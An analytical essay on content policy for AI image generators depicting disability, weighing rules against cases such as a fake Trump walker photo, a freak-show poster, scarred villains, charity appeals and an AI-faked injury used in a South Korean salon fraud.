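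Politicians are different because satire of them doesn't need their consent. In December 2025, an account on X posted a picture of Donald Trump using a walker, with a caption that began "BREAKING" and described the image as leaked. Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, used the picture's SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, to identify it as Google's output. He thought the picture might be satire, because Trump had just signed an order intended to limit states' regulation of AI.

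Grace Dow, a disabled writer who uses a walker, argues in *Weaponized Disability* (2026) that such pictures harm many people besides Trump because they present a mobility aid as shameful. She makes the same complaint about a July 2024 cover of The Economist, which showed a walker bearing the presidential seal under the words "No Way to Run a Country".

The caution rule would stop the fake photo of Trump with a walker, but it would also stop a textbook illustration of Franklin Roosevelt in his wheelchair. Parity would allow the fake photo as readily as one of Trump with a golf club. The deception question works better here, because it would stop the fake photo for showing Trump with a device that no reputable outlet had reported him using. The service could offer an obvious cartoon instead, though the cartoon might still be mockery if the joke is that people with walkers can't govern.

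The Economist cover is a harder test of the four questions. A generator should probably draw it, so the ridicule question can't be an automatic reason to refuse political commentary. The cover shows no real person and deceives nobody, but its joke depends on the walker as a sign of unfitness, so a strict reading of the ridicule question would lead to a refusal, which Dow might welcome. But a generator that can't draw what a mainstream magazine has printed restricts political argument, and ridicule does less damage when it isn't directed at a particular person.

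A depiction of disability can deceive people without mocking anyone. Tuquero (2026), in *Facebook users shared a supposed video of Trump at Walter Reed hospital*, describes an AI-generated video in which two men seem to help Trump walk. It spread in April 2026, two weeks after unfounded rumours about his health, and people shared it as proof that he had gone to hospital. A service that checked only for ridicule would have no grounds for blocking it.

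### Freak shows, villains and appeals for money

Suppose a history museum wants a poster for an exhibition about freak shows, and the curator asks for an 1890s sideshow banner with an armless man drinking tea with his feet, under the words "Marvel of Nature". This may be the most offensive-looking request of the nine, and the caution rule would block it. Parity gives no clear answer, because the nearest non-disabled counterpart might be a circus strongman, and exaggerating a strongman's muscles doesn't carry the same history as exhibiting a man for his missing arms.

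Applying the four questions, the service can draw the poster, because the performer is invented and the museum is showing ridicule to examine it. A convincing imitation could later pass for a real historical poster, so it should carry a modern date and a credit. If the museum wants a real performer, an archive photograph would be better than an invented likeness.

A user could lie about working for a museum, but the lie would gain them little, since genuine sideshow posters are easy to find. The answer changes if the user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for his face on the banner.

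The United Nations guidelines don't discuss historical exhibitions. They warn staff against portraying disabled people as less than human or as extraordinary, and a faithful poster would contradict them because sideshow banners often did both. Their advice to consult disabled people still applies, and the organisers of the British exhibition of historical portraits worked with focus groups. The museum can do the same, but an image generator can't.

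Requests for a villain with a scar create the sharpest conflict between published guidance and what users want. Changing Faces, a British charity for people with visible differences such as scars, marks and burns, runs the campaign *I Am Not Your Villain* to get the film industry to stop using them as a shorthand for evil. In a survey for the charity, 39% of people with a visible difference had seen a villain with one, but only about 20% had seen a hero who looked like them, and 15% had seen a love interest with a visible difference. In 2018, the British Film Institute promised not to fund films that use scars or facial differences to represent negative traits.

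A generator should draw a scarred assassin for a screenwriter who asks for one, even though that screenwriter is the kind of person the campaign wants to persuade. The British Film Institute chose how to spend its own money, and filmmakers who disagree can look for money elsewhere. A ban in a widely used generator would affect many more people, including a burns survivor who would enjoy playing a villain. The caution rule might also block scarred heroes.

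Under parity, the service draws the assassin but has no reason to examine what happens when someone asks only for "a villain". The defaults question covers this. Suppose that users ask for equal numbers of heroes and villains, that 5% of requests for villains specify a scar, and that no request for a hero does. If the generator adds scars to 30% of the other villains and to 2% of the heroes, about 94% of the scarred characters will be villains:

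(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.02) ≈ 0.94

If the generator adds scars to only 2% of the other villains as well, the figure falls to 78%. Better defaults remove much of the imbalance without refusing anyone, but some remains because of users' own choices. Changing Faces would have to persuade users to choose differently, as it already tries to do with filmmakers.

In the last of these cases, a charity asks for "a disabled child for our winter appeal". Nothing in the picture looks sensitive, so even the caution rule would probably allow it. Under parity, a service that draws other children for appeals would draw this one. The four questions also fail to cover pity, which is neither ridicule nor arousal. The deception question applies only if the charity wants donors to think the child is real and will receive their money.

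By default, a generator might fill in the remaining details with a sad face and an empty room, since fundraisers have long used such pictures. The United Nations warns its staff against this "charity model", which treats disabled people as passive objects of kindness. UNICEF, which itself raises money for children, recommends active roles instead in its *10 considerations for developing content featuring persons with disabilities* (2025). The generator could draw the child building a snowman with friends. It shouldn't present her as a hero for doing so, because People with Disability Australia's *Guidelines* on images warn against inspirational pictures as well as patronising ones.

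If the charity then says it wants her to look sad, the service should comply. Some disabled children are sad in winter, perhaps because nobody has cleared the snow from the ramp.

### Two uses for a picture of an injury

Suppose a nurse asks for an illustration to teach colleagues how to recognise early skin damage where a prosthesis rubs against a residual limb. The caution rule would block the picture because it shows an injury. Parity doesn't clearly apply, because there is no equivalent picture of someone without a residual limb. Under the four questions, the service would draw it unless the nurse had uploaded an identifiable patient's photo without permission.

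The United Nations advises staff to focus on the person, not the impairment or device. This advice suits a news photo but would ruin this illustration. The guidelines accept medical settings when relevant, and suggest showing disabled people there in several roles. If the nurse wanted a picture of the whole clinic, one of the staff could have a prosthesis. The nurse would need to check that the generator hadn't given it to a patient instead.

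Accuracy matters more here than in a portrait, because nurses who learn from a plausible but wrong pattern of redness could miss real damage. Someone with clinical knowledge has to check the image, whichever rule the service follows.

A fraudster can ask for almost the same picture. Han (2026), in *Hand over 400,000 won*, reports on a woman who paid 130,000 won for a treatment at a nail salon in Changwon, South Korea, in December 2025. About four hours later, she sent the owner a photo of severely swollen fingers and demanded just over 400,000 won to cover a refund and medical expenses. She had made the photo with AI, using ChatGPT according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Injury Used in Attempted Nail Salon Fraud in South Korea* (2026).

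The request "make my fingers look swollen" isn't obscene or hateful, and swollen fingers aren't an impairment that parity would protect. The caution rule might also miss the request, because there is no blood. The deception question would have led to a refusal if the woman had mentioned the refund, but she had no reason to.

A visible label could separate some honest users from dishonest ones even when neither says why they want the image. A photo with "simulated injury" printed across the wrist is still useful to a first-aid trainer, but not to someone seeking a fraudulent payout. The label's position matters because a fraudster may crop it out or paint over it. Some honest users, such as film-makers, would need a version without the label.

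The British insurer Aviva (2026) says more claims now include AI-generated images, particularly of cars and accident scenes. It detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, but this total covers every kind of fraud and doesn't show how often people fake injuries. Forged documents can bring in more money than fake pictures. The Asia Business Daily's *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts* reports that a court in Busan sentenced a man to two years in prison for using forged certificates to collect 150 million won.

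### Why guidance makes a bad filter

The published guidelines are most useful for details that the user leaves open. For "a woman with cerebral palsy at work", the United Nations guidelines would suggest good lighting, the same framing as for her colleagues, and a focus on her job. They also suggest a range of emotions, so she needn't smile in every version. Mack and colleagues advise developers to use neutral or positive expressions unless the prompt specifies otherwise, or to ask the user for more detail.

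Users sometimes ask for what the guidance discourages. One participant in the study by Mack and colleagues wanted a picture of epilepsy to show a seizure. Someone writing a first-aid leaflet might want the same thing. Another participant objected to a picture of a disabled man using a computer alone, because he thought disabled people needed help. That belief is false, but if he asks for a helper, the picture will still show an ordinary scene from some people's lives. The generator should draw a seizure or a helper when a user requests one, but shouldn't add either when the user hasn't asked for it.

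Language causes similar trouble. The United Nations tells its staff to avoid "handicapped" and "disabled person", although it respects organisations of disabled people that choose otherwise. This guidance does little harm as a house style, but an image generator that used it as a list of blocked words would stop the wheelchair user who wanted a sticker from Firefly, along with anyone who describes herself the way Stella Young did.

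*Inclusive Avatar Guidelines for People with Disabilities* (2025) may be a better model for developers. It sets out 17 guidelines drawn from earlier research and interviews with 60 disabled people. They cover bodies, movement, assistive devices and the controls people use to customise an avatar. Guidance on controls lets users decide how they appear, which guidance on finished pictures tends not to do.

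### What a single request can't reveal

All three rules depend on evidence, and the image model has only part of it. The table shows who has the rest.

| Who | Evidence available | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The image model and its checks | The prompt, uploads and conversation | A stated wish to mock or deceive; an edit to another person's body |
| The image service, across an account | Earlier requests, refusals and uploaded faces | Someone altering many different women |
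| The social media platform | Captions, profiles, sales links and related accounts | A fake news photo; a network of invented influencers |
| The insurer, hospital or shop | Original files, medical records and the claimant | A fake injury |

For example, 404 Media traced the Down syndrome accounts to one network because they reused biographies and videos, and some linked to the same sales pages. A request to alter one face contains none of this evidence. The model can refuse the edit for lack of consent, but if the user lies about consent or makes the picture with another tool, only the platform hosting the accounts can detect the network.

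The image service can learn more by looking at an account over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100 people who claim to have a woman's consent for such an edit are lying in order to run fake accounts. Suppose also that these users are three times as likely as honest ones to return with a photo of another woman. After *k* more women, the odds that a user is lying are

(1/99) × 3ᵏ

The probability is about 3% with one extra woman and about 71% with five. The calculation overstates the probability because it treats each upload as independent evidence, when an honest make-up artist on a film might also upload six actors in one afternoon. The service should therefore ask for better proof of consent rather than close the account.

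Checks of this kind reduce privacy because a service has to keep records of users' requests, some of them about their own bodies. A woman who makes 30 portraits with her residual limb visible isn't suspicious, so the check should count how many other people's faces a user alters rather than how often they mention an impairment.

An image service's watermark gives a platform some evidence that a picture is AI-generated, so the platform can label it automatically even if the person who posted it doesn't. That would help with the fetishised images of disabled women, which often had no AI label, according to OECD's *AI Generates Fetishised Images of Disabled Women, Sparking Outrage* (2026). A label would warn viewers but wouldn't help a woman whose stolen video was used to make the content, so the platform also needs a way for her to have it removed.

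People outside the technology companies can often make the simplest checks. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) suggests that insurers ask for original files and for photos from several angles, with an object for scale. The salon owner in Changwon read the customer's medical certificate and noticed that it listed muscle pain and a stomach complaint, which had nothing to do with fingernails. The owner then went to the hospital, which confirmed that the certificate was forged.
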